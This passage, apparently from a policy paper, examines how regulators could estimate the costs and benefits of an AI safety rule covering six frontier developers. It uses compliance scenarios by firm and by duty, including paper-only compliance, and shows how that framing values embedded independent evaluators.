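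Having few firms makes the outcome more variable but doesn't bias the expected value. If each developer has a 90% chance of complying, regardless of its risk, the expected net benefit is 90% of $140 million, or $126 million, whether there are six firms or six thousand.

The first problem with these conditions is that the chance of complying probably does depend on the risk, since the company with the most capable model has the most to lose from a delay and the most to hide in its test results. An analyst might be able to measure that link across thousands of firms, but with only six has to rely on judgment about particular companies.

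The firms' decisions aren't independent either. Developers have made their safeguards depend on what competitors do, so one company's retreat makes others more likely to follow. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all six comply and a 10% chance that none does. Average compliance is still 90%, but a single estimate of $126 million would describe an outcome that could never happen. Regulators would also want a plan for the 10% chance that the rule achieves nothing.

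Regulators won't be able to correct the borrowed rate quickly from experience. All six developers would comply for three straight years 15% of the time if the true yearly rate were 90%, and 83% of the time if it were 99%. A clean record would therefore favor the higher rate without ruling out the lower one. Over the same three years, inspectors who visited a random thousand renovators could estimate their compliance rate to within a few points.

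With so few firms, an average compliance rate is unreliable, but an agency can do without one because it can read all six safety frameworks and compare each company's reports with its promises.

### Scenarios by firm and by duty

The formula can handle a rule with several duties if the analyst gives each duty its own effectiveness and cost and records which firms carry it out. In this example, the same six firms have two duties. Filing reports costs each firm $2 million a year and removes 2% of its risk. Testing models thoroughly and fixing what the tests reveal costs $8 million and removes 18%. The example assumes that the effects add up, which overstates the value of reporting, since a report is worth little if the firm has not done the testing.

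Six firms with two duties each have 12 duties to carry out.

| Scenario | Duties done | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm does both | 12 of 12 | $200 million | $60 million | $140 million |
| The riskiest firm tests but files no reports | 11 of 12 | $190 million | $58 million | $132 million |
| The riskiest firm files reports but doesn't test | 11 of 12 | $110 million | $52 million | $58 million |
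| All file reports, but only the riskiest firm tests | 7 of 12 | $110 million | $20 million | $90 million |
| All file reports and pay for tests that find nothing | 12 of 12 on paper | $20 million | $60 million | −$40 million |

The rule can yield more when companies carry out 7 of the 12 duties than when they carry out 11, depending on which company does the testing. It loses money in only one scenario, which a count of filings would record as perfect compliance. Sensitivity tests that vary a single compliance rate for the whole industry, as EPA's did in the lead-paint analysis, would not show either result.

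The agency could choose scenarios to suit a conclusion it had already reached, a risk Giles also warned about with single compliance rates. Scenarios are easier to challenge, however, because each one is a claim about how a certain kind of company would respond to a particular duty, and people who know those companies can dispute it. They would have no such basis for arguing over whether the right rate is 75% or 85%.

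Publishing the scenarios is also awkward because an agency can't easily predict in public that a named company will cheat, and with six firms, readers will guess who "the riskiest firm" is. The agency could describe firms by their share of the risk, as the table does, and send OIRA a confidential version with names. The 2024 proposal would have treated companies' answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, so the government has some practice keeping such material out of public documents.

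The breakdown also lets an agency estimate the value of enforcement. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan would both put evaluators inside the companies, and Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions. Suppose a team of evaluators at the riskiest firm costs $5 million a year. An analysis that assumed full compliance would count only their cost, as with the spot checks on renovators. But the rule's net benefit is $82 million higher if that firm tests than if it only files reports, so the evaluators pay for themselves if they raise the chance of testing by about six percentage points.
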